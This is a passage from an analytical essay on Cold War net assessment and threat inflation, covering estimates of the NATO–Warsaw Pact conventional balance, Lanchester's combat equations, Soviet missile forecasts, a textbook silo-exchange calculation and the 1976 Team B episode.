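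Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, treats double standards in judging intelligence as one of four marks of threat inflation. The other three are:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a consistent run of worst-case claims about questions that have little to do with each other;
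- circular reasoning, as when officials used Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

Judging both sides by one standard directly addresses double standards. It may also expose a series of worst-case assumptions about a rival, if the analyst has to make equally harsh assumptions about his own side. It does much less to correct circular reasoning about the rival's intentions.

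### Why governments exaggerate threats

How much a comparison can help depends on why governments exaggerate threats, and scholars disagree about that. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, sort the explanations into realist, psychological, constructivist and domestic political ones.

Realists argue that leaders cannot know what a rival intends, so they prepare for the worst. Garthoff describes this reasoning among American intelligence officers, who thought that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". He adds that they almost never considered whether Soviet programs were partly a response to American ones. Many realists think that what looks like threat inflation is usually a disagreement over worst cases, which only hindsight can settle. If they are right, comparing both sides can reduce uncertainty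 about how their forces would perform, but would do little to reduce uncertainty about intentions.

Comparing both sides should help more when overestimates have psychological causes. Explanations of this kind draw on work by the political scientist Robert Jervis and others on how leaders misperceive each other. In one common bias, the fundamental attribution error, people explain a rival's arms purchases by the rival's aggressive character and their own by the need to defend themselves. An analyst who has to explain both sides' purchases in the same terms may notice this bias. But people also fit new facts to what they already believe. In Jervis's account of Iraq, Americans knew that Saddam Hussein had sought nuclear weapons before, so they may have read his lack of cooperation as a sign that he was hiding a program. Comparing Iraqi forces with American ones would not have corrected that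 inference.

Constructivists argue that a society's identity, history and values shape what its leaders see as a threat. A net assessor who grew up in the same society probably shares much of that outlook, so comparing both sides would help least with overestimates that come from it.

Domestic political explanations of threat inflation focus on who gains from it. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that a large military greatly benefits a few organizations but costs each taxpayer little, so few outsiders have reason to study the claims behind it. Those claims can mislead without being false. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches, and tells true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, misleads by leaving out how unlikely an avalanche is. This explanation makes the strongest case for assigning the comparison to someone who doesn't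 buy weapons.

### Does it help to have no budget to defend?

American forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles around 1960 only partly support the premise. The Air Force, which had its own bombers and missiles to pay for, consistently gave the highest figures. But Garthoff also reports that the Army and Navy, which had budgets too, gave the lowest and most nearly correct ones. The CIA, which bought no missiles, gave higher figures than either. Budget interests may explain the Air Force's error, but they don't explain why the CIA was less accurate than the Army and Navy.

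Rival interests may also check each other. The Cato Institute argues in general terms that if the Army exaggerates an enemy to get more soldiers, the Air Force may correct the record to protect its own share of the money. This works only when the services' interests conflict. If a larger threat would raise all their budgets, none has much reason to object.

In 1979 and 1980, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency and all the services' intelligence chiefs objected to a comparison in the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, had added indicators of what the two sides' forces could actually do to each other, which made Soviet capabilities look smaller. The chiefs argued that comparing American with foreign forces was the Pentagon's job, a rule that went back to the late 1940s, and the 1980 estimate came out with two complete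 sets of key judgments. Yet the Pentagon raised no objection in 1983 when intelligence documents stated that the United States had faltered while Soviet programs continued. The episode is good evidence that comparisons can lower an estimate. It also suggests that organizations with budgets at stake welcome or resist comparisons depending on the result.

An analyst with no weapons to buy can still have a policy to promote. In a review in The National Interest, Desch argues that Marshall had a consistent policy agenda, since he told Americans to plan for an endless arms competition. Desch also notes that Marshall's office, however independent it was of the services, paid outside contractors who had reason to admire it. The premise should therefore be only that having no weapons to buy removes one motive to exaggerate.

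### Do leaders act on the result?

The war in Ukraine provides recent evidence that estimates matter. Eliot Cohen (the former assistant in Marshall's office) and O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that experts grossly overestimated the Russian military before the invasion of February 2022. Many expected a quick Russian victory, and some argued publicly that military aid to Ukraine would make no difference. Cohen and O'Brien conclude that this pessimism restricted the aid. They strongly favor arming Ukraine, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But if they are right, an overestimate can also lead a government to do too little, because it thinks resistance is hopeless.

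One argument against the premise is that leaders often choose a policy before they read the estimate. Kaufmann argues that senior officials in the Bush administration had decided on regime change in Iraq and selected intelligence for its political usefulness. An October 2002 intelligence estimate judged that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration kept describing him as impossible to deter.

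Jervis and Kaufmann disagree about why officials overestimated the threat from Iraq, and the reason affects whether net assessment could have helped. A better assessment might have changed officials' minds if they honestly misread Iraq, but if they chose the estimates that suited them, they would have ignored it or quoted only the alarming half. Both accounts could be partly true, since people who want a war may also sincerely believe in the threat.

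Desch found only two references to Marshall in the memoirs of the defense secretaries he served, one of them perfunctory. This is weak evidence that they ignored his advice, because secretaries can say little in print about classified matters. But it does put the burden of proof on those who say his office's assessments changed decisions.

### Shared errors and real threats

Even a fair comparison will be wrong if the facts going into it are wrong. The experts who misjudged the war in Ukraine had considered both countries, but they overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine, so the errors reinforced each other. CNAS (2022) lists among the reasons corruption and falsified reports inside the Russian forces, and an initial war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and exercises. An analyst could therefore have read that doctrine correctly and still made a bad forecast. When a net assessment and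 a one-sided estimate rely on the same faulty intelligence, their agreement doesn't confirm either.

Because net assessment aims for accuracy, comparing both sides should also raise an estimate that was too low. In the tank example, suppose instead that 90 percent of Red's tanks are ready and only 45 percent of Blue's. The usable forces are then 2,700 and 900, a ratio of 3 to 1 in Red's favor. That is twice the ratio in the raw count, and Blue's leaders should be alarmed.

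Some critics think that threats have nearly always been inflated. The Cato Institute's *Assessing International Threats During and After the Cold War* claims that every threat Americans have come to accept as significant in the last several decades was then inflated. If so, accurate comparisons would usually be reassuring. But the claim covers only threats that people already worried about, not dangers they failed to notice. Garthoff, who is hardly an alarmist, found that from 1963 to 1968 American estimates systematically understated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. An analyst who lowered every worrying estimate on principle would have made that error larger.

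### What would count for or against the argument

If the argument is right, net assessments should have been more accurate than one-sided estimates written at the same time from the same intelligence. They should also have raised some estimates and lowered others, because a method that always shifts estimates in the same direction probably reflects the outlook of the people using it. And there should be some evidence that they influenced officials, such as a secretary of defense who bought different forces or stopped repeating a claim after reading an assessment.

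The argument would be weaker if the assessments described American faults in detail but counted Soviet forces at their full strength on paper, or if analysts with no budgets to defend erred as badly as the military services did. If secretaries read accurate assessments and set them aside, the method could keep its reputation but would not have served as a check.

It is hard to assess a forecaster's judgment from a single forecast. As Friedman points out, a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. A better test is to collect many judgments made at 70 percent and see whether about 70 percent of them come true. Secrecy prevents outsiders from doing this for Marshall's office, but they can examine the disputes over armies in Europe, nuclear forces and the Soviet defense burden, where later evidence helps to show whose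 estimates were closer to the truth.

Net assessment should also be judged against quicker remedies. Friedman found that two minutes of training, in which officials saw data on patterns of overconfidence, significantly improved their judgments. If a short briefing corrects estimates just as well, a method that can take years needs other benefits to justify it.

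## The balance of armies in Europe

Through the 1950s, Western officials often said that the Soviet army had 175 divisions, while NATO could put about 25 on the front in Central Europe. A division is a formation of roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers with its own tanks and artillery. Taken at face value, those figures meant that only nuclear weapons could stop a Soviet invasion. This view of the balance has lasted. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), an article on why American troops stayed in Europe in the early Cold War, finds that even leading advocates of bringing troops home have taken for granted that Western Europe was overwhelmingly inferior in material terms.

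### Recounting the Soviet divisions

In the early 1960s, civilian systems analysts in McNamara's Pentagon checked the figure of 175 Soviet divisions. Alain Enthoven, an economist from RAND, led them, and he and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later described the work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts first noticed that the US Army got 16 divisions out of about a million soldiers, while the Soviet army supposedly got 175 out of about two million, more than five times as many per soldier. Equipping all 175 divisions to the American standard would also have cost far more than the Soviets could plausibly afford.

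The analysts then found that many Soviet divisions were cadre units, with officers and some equipment but few soldiers, and could not fight until the army called up reservists to fill them. Even at full strength, a Soviet division was smaller than an American one and had far fewer supply and repair troops. Enthoven and Smith set aside the divisions that existed mainly on paper and compared the two alliances' remaining forces by combat troops, by artillery, tanks and trucks, and by indexes of cost and firepower. Each time they found that the alliances were about equal on the ground.

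The result suited McNamara, who wanted NATO to depend less on using nuclear weapons early and had to persuade the allies that a conventional defense was possible. But Enthoven's office had no divisions of its own to pay for. The interviewer in American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* later remarked to Enthoven, by then a health economist at Stanford, that both his careers had meant weighing professionals' opinions against those of independent analysts. The Nixon administration, which had no reason to protect McNamara's reputation, came to a similar view of the balance. Its account, *The Military Situation in Europe*, called NATO's active peacetime forces "roughly comparable" to the Warsaw Pact's but warned that the Pact had a significant advantage in mobilizing.

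The recount came about a decade before ONA opened and was done by systems analysts, whose approach Marshall had grown tired of. Much of it was ordinary intelligence work on the Soviet side alone, such as finding out how many men a cadre division had. But the figure of 175 divisions had looked unremarkable until someone compared it with the American figure.

### Giving each division a score

Analysts still needed a way to compare divisions that differed in size and equipment. In 1977, a CIA analyst put a Soviet tank division at 9,500 people and 325 medium tanks, an American armored division at 15,400 people and 324 tanks, and a West German one at 24,000 people and 315 tanks. Major General Paul Gorman, who oversaw the intelligence agencies' joint estimates of conventional forces, explained the US Army's solution in a 1979 article for the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*.

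The Army first gave every weapon an index of effectiveness relative to a standard weapon of the same type. One version of the index for tanks was

index = 0.60 × firepower + 0.15 × mobility + 0.25 × survivability

The three weights came from a poll of military professionals. On this scale the American M60A1 tank scored 1.00 and the Soviet T-72 scored 1.37.

To score a whole division, the Army multiplied each weapon's index by a weight for its category and by the number of such weapons, and added up the results. One set of weights gave a tank 64 points in attack and 55 in defense, compared with about 1 point for a rifle. A force of 300 T-72s on the attack would therefore contribute

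1.37 × 64 × 300 = 26,304 points

Analysts usually divided the total by 53,651, the score of an American armored division on the defensive, and gave the result in armored division equivalents. An attacking Soviet tank division scored 37,889, or 0.71 of an equivalent. If three such Soviet divisions attacked two American armored divisions, they would lead by 1.5 to 1 in divisions but by only 1.06 to 1 in points. For Central Europe as a whole, the CIA analyst James Carson calculated in 1977 that the Pact led by 2.3 to 1 in divisions and 1.7 to 1 in points.

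The points look more precise than they are. Gorman warned that the more weapons an analyst adds together, the more the original judgments dominate the result. Another set of scores in use at the time gave the T-72 an index of 1.22 and the M60A1 1.03, which made the Soviet tank 18 percent better instead of 37 percent. The method also gave no points for radar, communications, training or morale. Supply troops added nothing beyond their own weapons, so the extra 14,500 people in a West German armored division barely counted, though they might have kept its tanks running for weeks longer. *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study that used these scores, included an appendix on NATO's emphasis on support troops and how it affected the balance.

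Carson also had poor data on American forces. He credited an American mechanized division with 270 medium tanks, but the one Gorman had taken command of in Germany the month before Carson's paper came out had 392. Carson, an intelligence analyst, had made the Soviet Union look relatively stronger by undercounting American tanks, and more study of the Soviet Union could not have corrected that error.

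### Lanchester's square law

Scores measure what each side has. To say who would win, an analyst needs a theory of how forces destroy each other, and the classic one comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War. Suppose that Blue has B units and Red has R, and that every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Let b be the rate at which one Blue unit destroys Red units, and r the rate at which one Red unit destroys Blue ones. Then

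dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives bB dB = rR dR. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the two sides have B₀ and R₀ units, gives

b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²)

The sides are evenly matched, meaning that they would wipe each other out, when

bB₀² = rR₀²

Numbers count twice over in this law, because an extra unit both adds fire and gives the enemy one more target to deal with. If 2,000 Blue units face 3,000 Red ones, each Blue unit has to be 2.25 times as effective as a Red unit for an even match, since

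2.25 × 2,000² = 3,000² = 9,000,000

Two armies with equal points scores can still fight to a lopsided result. Suppose Blue has 2,000 units and Red has 3,000. If each Blue unit is worth 1.5 Red units, the scores are equal, because 2,000 × 1.5 = 3,000. But if Blue's units are 1.5 times as effective under Lanchester's square law, Red wins with about 1,732 units left.

The law leaves out most of what soldiers worry about, including terrain. In a forest or a narrow valley, only a few units can fight at once, so Red's extra units have to wait. Lanchester had a second law for this kind of fighting, in which strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square, and under it an advantage of 1.5 would be enough for Blue. A real front has both open and broken ground, so the advantage Blue needs is probably between 1.5 and 2.25.

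Reinforcement and surprise can matter even more. In the even match, Blue has 2,000 units, each 2.25 times as effective as one of Red's. If 500 more Blue units arrive before the fighting starts, Blue wins with 1,500 left. If a surprise attack instead destroys 500 of Blue's original units in their barracks, Red wins with about 1,984 left. Whether NATO began to mobilize a few days earlier or later could have decided which case applied. The equations also leave out aircraft, which destroy tanks but are not among the units that tanks shoot at. They assume that neither side retreats, concentrates its forces or gives up.

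### The dispute in *International Security*

Official opinion in the 1980s was gloomy. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, warned that his forces could not hold out for long without nuclear weapons. *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that the allies had never fielded the divisions, aircraft or supplies their own strategy required. Three political scientists disagreed, mostly in the journal *International Security*, and each used a different method.

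In "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe" (1982), John Mearsheimer compared the two sides without equations, using armored division equivalents, a measure by which the Pact had only a modest lead. He then examined the border sector by sector. To win quickly, the Soviets would have to break through somewhere, and he relied on an old military rule of thumb that attackers need about three times the defender's strength at that point. Hills, woods and towns left the Soviets only a few good routes for tanks, and each route had room for a limited number of divisions. He concluded that NATO had enough troops to cover the whole front and could force a long war of attrition. This assumed that NATO's governments would start to mobilize soon after the Pact did, and he acknowledged that the Pact's advantage would grow dangerously if they waited.

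Barry Posen argued in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984) that NATO could not choose intelligently among possible improvements without a careful assessment of the balance. His model tracked the length of the front as well as losses. When attackers push into a defended line, the line bulges and gets longer, so the defender needs more troops to cover it just as he is losing them. Posen estimated how quickly each side would lose forces, how fast the Pact would advance, how many enemy vehicles aircraft would destroy, and how many troops NATO needed per kilometer, then asked whether NATO would run out of troops before the Pact did. NATO held if it was right to spend so much on support troops, command and air power, but was in serious trouble if the Pact was right to put more of its resources into tanks and guns. Posen thought the assumptions favoring NATO were more plausible,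 but readers could see how much the result depended on them.

Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution rejected Lanchester's equations because they don't account for retreat. In his "adaptive dynamic model", a defender losing too many units falls back to reduce his losses, and an attacker losing too many slows down. The model calculates each day's losses and the ground given up. Under assumptions Epstein considered plausible, NATO could stop the Pact without giving up much territory.

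Eliot Cohen, who had worked in Marshall's office, attacked all three in "Toward Better Net Assessment" (1988). He called them optimists and thought they put too much trust in unclassified data. He objected that they treated the war as a contest of attrition along a line and expected more than a dozen democracies to mobilize promptly and together. Above all, he thought they had neglected Soviet plans to use surprise, deception, and early strikes on airfields and headquarters. Cohen offered no model of his own, but he wanted analysts to begin with each side's strategy and politics, which he thought would make them less confident in NATO.

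British archives later gave some support to his point about mobilization. An article in Military Strategy Magazine criticizes Mearsheimer by citing a 1977 assessment in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected two weeks' warning of an attack, and perhaps as little as two days. British officials also estimated that the Pact could gather 85 to 90 divisions in about 15 days. These papers are good evidence of what British officials feared but weaker evidence of what the Pact could do, because they are estimates of the rival alone.

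Mearsheimer and Posen replied to Cohen in the spring of 1989. They argued that he had repeatedly resolved uncertainties against NATO without calculating how his objections would change the outcome. A model, they said, at least made its assumptions visible, so that critics could change them and run it again. Cohen answered that a model built on poor data and a mistaken idea of the war gave only false precision. In the same issue, Epstein argued that history gave the three-to-one rule little support, while Mearsheimer defended the rule and attacked the workings of Epstein's model. The rule is hard to reconcile with the square law, under which a defender who can just hold off three times his number must be nine times as effective, unit for unit.

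Both sides were partly right. Cohen was right that the three models depended on political judgments about mobilization that no equation could supply. But he didn't say how much those judgments would have to change for NATO to lose, so his readers could not tell how serious the weakness was. Desch, in his review in The National Interest, calls Cohen's approach Delphic and doubts that it was a compelling critique. Cohen's complaint about Soviet thinking did match a wider concern. *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (December 1988), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, set out American and Soviet perspectives on the balance, drawing on workshops about each.

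Cohen, the best-known champion of net assessment in this debate, was a pessimist, which fits poorly with the argument that net assessment calms exaggerated fears. The three optimists had never worked for Marshall, but they also compared the two sides' forces, and they stated their assumptions more fully than Cohen did.

### What Marshall's office and its contractor found

Marshall's biographers, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who had both worked for him, credit him with seeing the weaknesses of the Pact's armies early. Desch quotes them as saying that he challenged the "exaggerated threat" to NATO in the intelligence agencies' worst-case assessments. Readers outside the government could not check the claim, because ONA's European assessments were still secret when the biography appeared. The best available evidence, from the office's contractors, is mixed.

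In September 1973 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first national net assessment, a comparison of the costs and capabilities of the American and Soviet militaries. A long series of studies of the armies in Europe took the name Project 186. Phillip Karber ran them at the BDM Corporation, a defense research company that received a good deal of ONA's money. Karber, a former Marine, had worked on a nuclear planning project for Schlesinger, according to the biography *Dr. Phillip A. Karber* (2016).

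Karber and his colleagues found that intelligence estimates had shown little change in the European balance between 1965 and 1977, because the usual measures were soldiers and divisions, and neither had changed much. The weapons had changed a great deal. Gorman reproduced their figures, which take account of both the number and the quality of weapons:

| Weapon | Pact points for each NATO point, 1965 | 1977 |
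|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Artillery | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Antitank guided missiles | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Light antitank weapons | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 1.1 | 1.3 |

From 1965 to 1977, NATO's total score rose by 42 percent and the Pact's by 69 percent. Karber put the Pact's overall lead in 1977 at 1.85 to 1, which implies about 1.55 to 1 in 1965. So the office's main contractor on Europe reported that the threat had grown faster than the usual estimates showed. This is evidence against the idea that ONA simply deflated the Soviet threat, but not against the method.

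The biographers' claim also assumes that the intelligence agencies' estimates were worst-case, but people who knew the estimates disagreed about whether they were. Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon official, accused the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) of crediting the Soviets with capabilities whenever it lacked information, much as Marshall had complained in 1973. He cited exaggerated estimates of Soviet readiness, rates of fire and speed of mobilization. He also noticed that many American intelligence officers tended to underrate NATO's other armies because they had served alongside allied troops and seen their faults. Gorman thought some of this was fair but believed DIA had more often understated Soviet conventional forces. His evidence came mostly from the Navy, whose own comparison showed that DIA's projections of the Soviet fleet had usually been too low.

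The CIA was not especially alarmist either. A briefing by the CIA (1976) listed the risk of nuclear war, and then NATO's ability to mount a "stout" conventional defense, among the reasons the Soviets would not attack. In 1977 Carson wrote that the balance was not fragile, but warned that it was slowly shifting toward the Pact.

The agencies mainly lacked a comparison they could all endorse. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Forces Opposite NATO* (1975), the agencies' joint estimate, described the Pact's forces, and some officials wanted the 1979 edition to compare them with NATO's. DIA and the military services blocked the comparison. When Gorman asked a DIA office to update a chart of Soviet tank armor against the penetrating power of American antitank weapons, the office told him that it had no access to American data and that such work was outside its charter. Some public comparisons were lopsided.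 In 1981 the first edition of *Soviet Military Power*, a glossy Pentagon brochure, counted the Soviet Union's allies but left out America's.

Karber's most useful contribution may have been a test of his own method. In 1979 his team scored the armies that fought in France in 1940 and found them fairly even overall, with the Allies ahead in tanks. The Germans won in six weeks because of where they put their divisions:

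| Sector | German divisions | Allied divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and Belgium | 29 | 57 |
| Maginot Line | 19 | 44 |
| Ardennes | 45 | 15 |

In the Ardennes the Germans led by 3 to 1 in divisions and 4 to 1 in points. Theater-wide totals could not have revealed this advantage, and Karber concluded that the scores meant little without further analysis. Pentagon analysts applied the lesson to a possible war in 1984. They calculated that a Pact army of 89 divisions could lead NATO by about 6 to 1 in points at its chosen breakthrough sectors while keeping some advantage everywhere else. If it accepted equality elsewhere, it could reach 8.3 to 1. They cautioned that these ratios did not predict who would win. Still, an honest comparison could alarm NATO's commanders without any worst-case assumption about the total size of the Pact's forces.

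Marshall's grounds for optimism came from things the scores ignored. He paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés, which revealed deep ethnic divisions and demographic problems in the Soviet army. Desch says that Marshall was reportedly less pessimistic about the conventional balance afterward. This is the clearest sign that his office corrected a view of the Soviet army as free of such problems. However, interviews with people who chose to leave a country can make its army look worse than it is, and no one has shown that these interviews changed NATO's planning.

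### The Gulf War and the evidence after 1989

In February 1991 an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army, which had largely Soviet equipment, in 100 hours of ground fighting. Krepinevich and Watts say Marshall foresaw an easy victory. Desch thinks the result fits the views of the 1980s optimists better than it fits Cohen's. Mearsheimer, one of those optimists, had predicted a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American deaths. Epstein, another, had used his model to estimate that roughly 3,300 to 16,000 Americans would be killed or wounded. About 150 Americans died in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded, so even Epstein's model, which Cohen had considered too optimistic about NATO, greatly overestimated American casualties against Iraq.

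The Gulf War was a fair test of the weapon scores, and they predicted its results badly. One set that Karber used rated the new American M1 tank at 1.35 and the T-72 at 1.22, an advantage of about 11 percent. In Iraq, crews in improved M1s destroyed large numbers of T-72s and lost very few tanks themselves. Part of the difference came from equipment. The Americans by then had a better gun and sights that worked through smoke and darkness, while the Iraqis had export versions of the T-72. Stephen Biddle, in "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), argued that skill mattered just as much. The Iraqis dug poor positions and posted few lookouts, and American technology made these mistakes disastrous. He thought the same technology would have achieved much less against a more skillful defender.

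The Gulf War was a much weaker test of the European balance. The coalition had five months to bring in its forces without interference, bombed for more than five weeks, and then attacked in open desert. NATO would have been defending, perhaps at a few days' notice, against an army larger and better trained than Iraq's, with a powerful air force. The war gives good reason to think that Western analysts had undervalued their own side's training and electronics, but it doesn't show whether NATO's governments would have mobilized in time, which was the weakest point in the optimists' case.

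Evidence from the Pact is mixed. In January 1989 it reported having 59,470 tanks, more than the 51,500 NATO had estimated two months earlier. The counts used different definitions, and the Pact's included light tanks, but Western governments had plainly not invented the Soviet tank fleet. After German reunification, West German officers took over the East German army and found that it had kept most of its soldiers in barracks, ready to move at very short notice. The pessimists had therefore been right about the equipment and readiness of at least part of the Pact.

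The records contain much less evidence on whether the Soviet Union's allies would have fought. In a 1979 Pentagon study that Gorman cites, the Polish, Czechoslovak and East German divisions accounted for 20.4 of the Pact's 70.9 armored division equivalents, or 29 percent. If the same share applied to Carson's estimate, a Pact lead of 1.7 to 1 would have fallen to about 1.2 to 1 without them. Within a year of the Pact publishing its tank count, the communist governments of all three countries had fallen, and none of the three armies had fought to save them. This may be some indication of how they would have behaved in a war with NATO, though soldiers who won't fire on their own people might still have fought a foreign enemy.

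## The nuclear balance and the Team B dispute

American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were far too high until 1961 and far too low for most of the following decade. From the mid-1970s, forecasts again erred on the high side, this time overestimating how quickly the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces. Missiles should have been easier to judge than armies, because American satellites could photograph the launchers from 1961 and analysts did not have to assess morale or whether allies would fight.

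### Missiles forecast and missiles found

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. American intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. They now changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and predicted a rapid buildup, which Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

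Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, gives both the forecasts and the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force) | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
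| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Garthoff blames the early overestimates on a lack of information and on assumptions that leaned toward the worst case. For example, the Soviets tested hardly any ICBMs for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took this to mean that the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought that it worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it.

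Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. Soviet leaders had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM and were waiting for a better one. Discovering this did not require comparing Soviet forces with American ones, and a net assessment written in 1960 from the same forecasts would have repeated the error.

Comparing the two sides' forces could have done more to prevent the underestimates that followed. Estimators in the mid-1960s assumed that a few hundred missiles would be enough for the Soviets to deter an attack. But the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it was deploying more than 1,000. Garthoff points out that this alone should have suggested that the Soviets would want more.

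### What Marshall could have known

In his review in The National Interest, Desch criticizes Marshall personally over the missile gap. In the late 1950s Marshall worked at RAND with Joseph Loftus, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, and through him saw secret material on Soviet nuclear forces that other RAND analysts could not see. Desch argues that Marshall should have known from this material that the gap was a myth. Yet Marshall advised the Gaither Committee, a panel that gave President Eisenhower a deeply alarming report on Soviet missiles in 1957, and later helped John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, which made the missile gap an issue.

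The charge is weak for 1957. The committee reported that November, when the Soviets had no ICBMs in service and the argument was about how many they would build. Knowing that their current arsenal was small could not settle that question. Desch also writes that Marshall "apparently failed to convince" the committee, which suggests he may have tried.

The charge is stronger for 1960. By then the pause in Soviet testing gave anyone with access to the intelligence a reason for doubt, and the Army and Navy had drawn the right conclusion from it. Still, the official estimate in August 1960 allowed for as many as 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, and the agencies did not cut their figures sharply until September 1961. Marshall had reason to be skeptical but no proof. Desch shows that Marshall worked for the campaign, but not that he supplied or endorsed its claims about missiles.

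According to Desch, Marshall's access to intelligence persuaded him that an American attack could destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and he favored building forces that could do so if war seemed unavoidable. He had seen that the Soviets were weaker than most people thought, and he concluded that the United States should plan for a more ambitious nuclear strategy.

### Calculating a nuclear exchange

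Whether such an attack would work depends on much more than the number of missiles. Analysts study the question with an exchange calculation, which estimates what each side would have left after one attacked the other's nuclear forces.

The calculation starts with one warhead and one silo, the underground concrete tube that protects a missile. Let C be the warhead's accuracy, measured as the distance from the target within which half of all such warheads land. Let L be the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. If misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that a working warhead destroys the silo is

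1 − 0.5^k, where k = (L ÷ C)²

The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power and shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness, the blast pressure it can withstand.

In an invented example, Red attacks Blue's 1,000 silos. Red's warheads have a lethal radius of 400 meters, and 80 percent of them work. If they also have an accuracy of 400 meters, a working warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo, so each warhead Red launches has a 40 percent chance. If Red aims two at each silo, the chance that a silo survives both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

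| Red's accuracy | Warheads aimed at each silo | Blue silos left |
|---|---|---|
| 400 meters | 2 | 360 |
| 400 meters | 4 | 130 |
| 300 meters | 2 | 188 |
| 200 meters | 2 | 63 |

Doubling Red's accuracy does more damage than doubling its number of warheads. Red would need warheads eight times as powerful to get the same result without improving accuracy. Blue could bring the number of surviving silos back to 360 only by making every silo eight times as hard.

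The result is therefore very sensitive to errors about accuracy, which satellites cannot photograph. If Red's true accuracy is 300 meters and Blue's analysts believe it is 200, they will report 63 surviving silos instead of 188. The calculation also overstates the attacker's success, because it assumes that the two warheads fail independently, that the first explosion doesn't wreck the second warhead, and that Blue doesn't launch its missiles when it sees the attack coming.

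Silos are also only part of Blue's force. Suppose that each silo missile carries two warheads and that Blue has another 2,500 on submarines at sea. If 360 silos survive, Blue has 3,220 warheads left. If only 63 survive, it has 2,626, or 18 percent fewer. Blue seems nearly disarmed when only its silos are counted, but it still seems able to destroy Red once its submarines are included.

American officials had this argument in the late 1970s about the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the western and central United States. After Soviet tests went better than expected in late 1977 and early 1978, the intelligence agencies predicted that Minuteman would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Politicians called this a "window of vulnerability". Garthoff reports that the agencies had overestimated Soviet accuracy and that by the mid-1980s they had moved the date to the early 1990s. The agencies had already noted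 in their 1973 estimate that the American deterrent as a whole would survive even if Minuteman did not.

Simple counts also conflicted. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs in 1969 and in total long-range missiles and bombers in 1973. But from 1970 the Americans were fitting their missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and the Soviets had no such missiles in service until 1975. In 1980 the United States still led by about 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

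The Soviets may not have relied on any of these measures. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, their mid-1980s estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had assessed trends in terms familiar to Americans and generally did not know how the Soviets would evaluate their own forces.

### Team B

By 1975 some prominent outsiders thought the intelligence agencies were too complacent about Soviet nuclear forces. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes what followed. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, asked President Ford to let a rival group examine the same secret evidence as the official estimators. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed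 in 1976.

Two of the three rival teams studied missile accuracy and air defense, and the Senate committee found their work constructive. The third, usually the one meant by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. His associates were William Van Cleave, a professor who favored stronger nuclear forces; the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt; and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Its advisory panel included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a record of the session on 18 August, mentions that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. Nitze, who joined the advisory panel, had helped write the Gaither Committee's report 19 years earlier.

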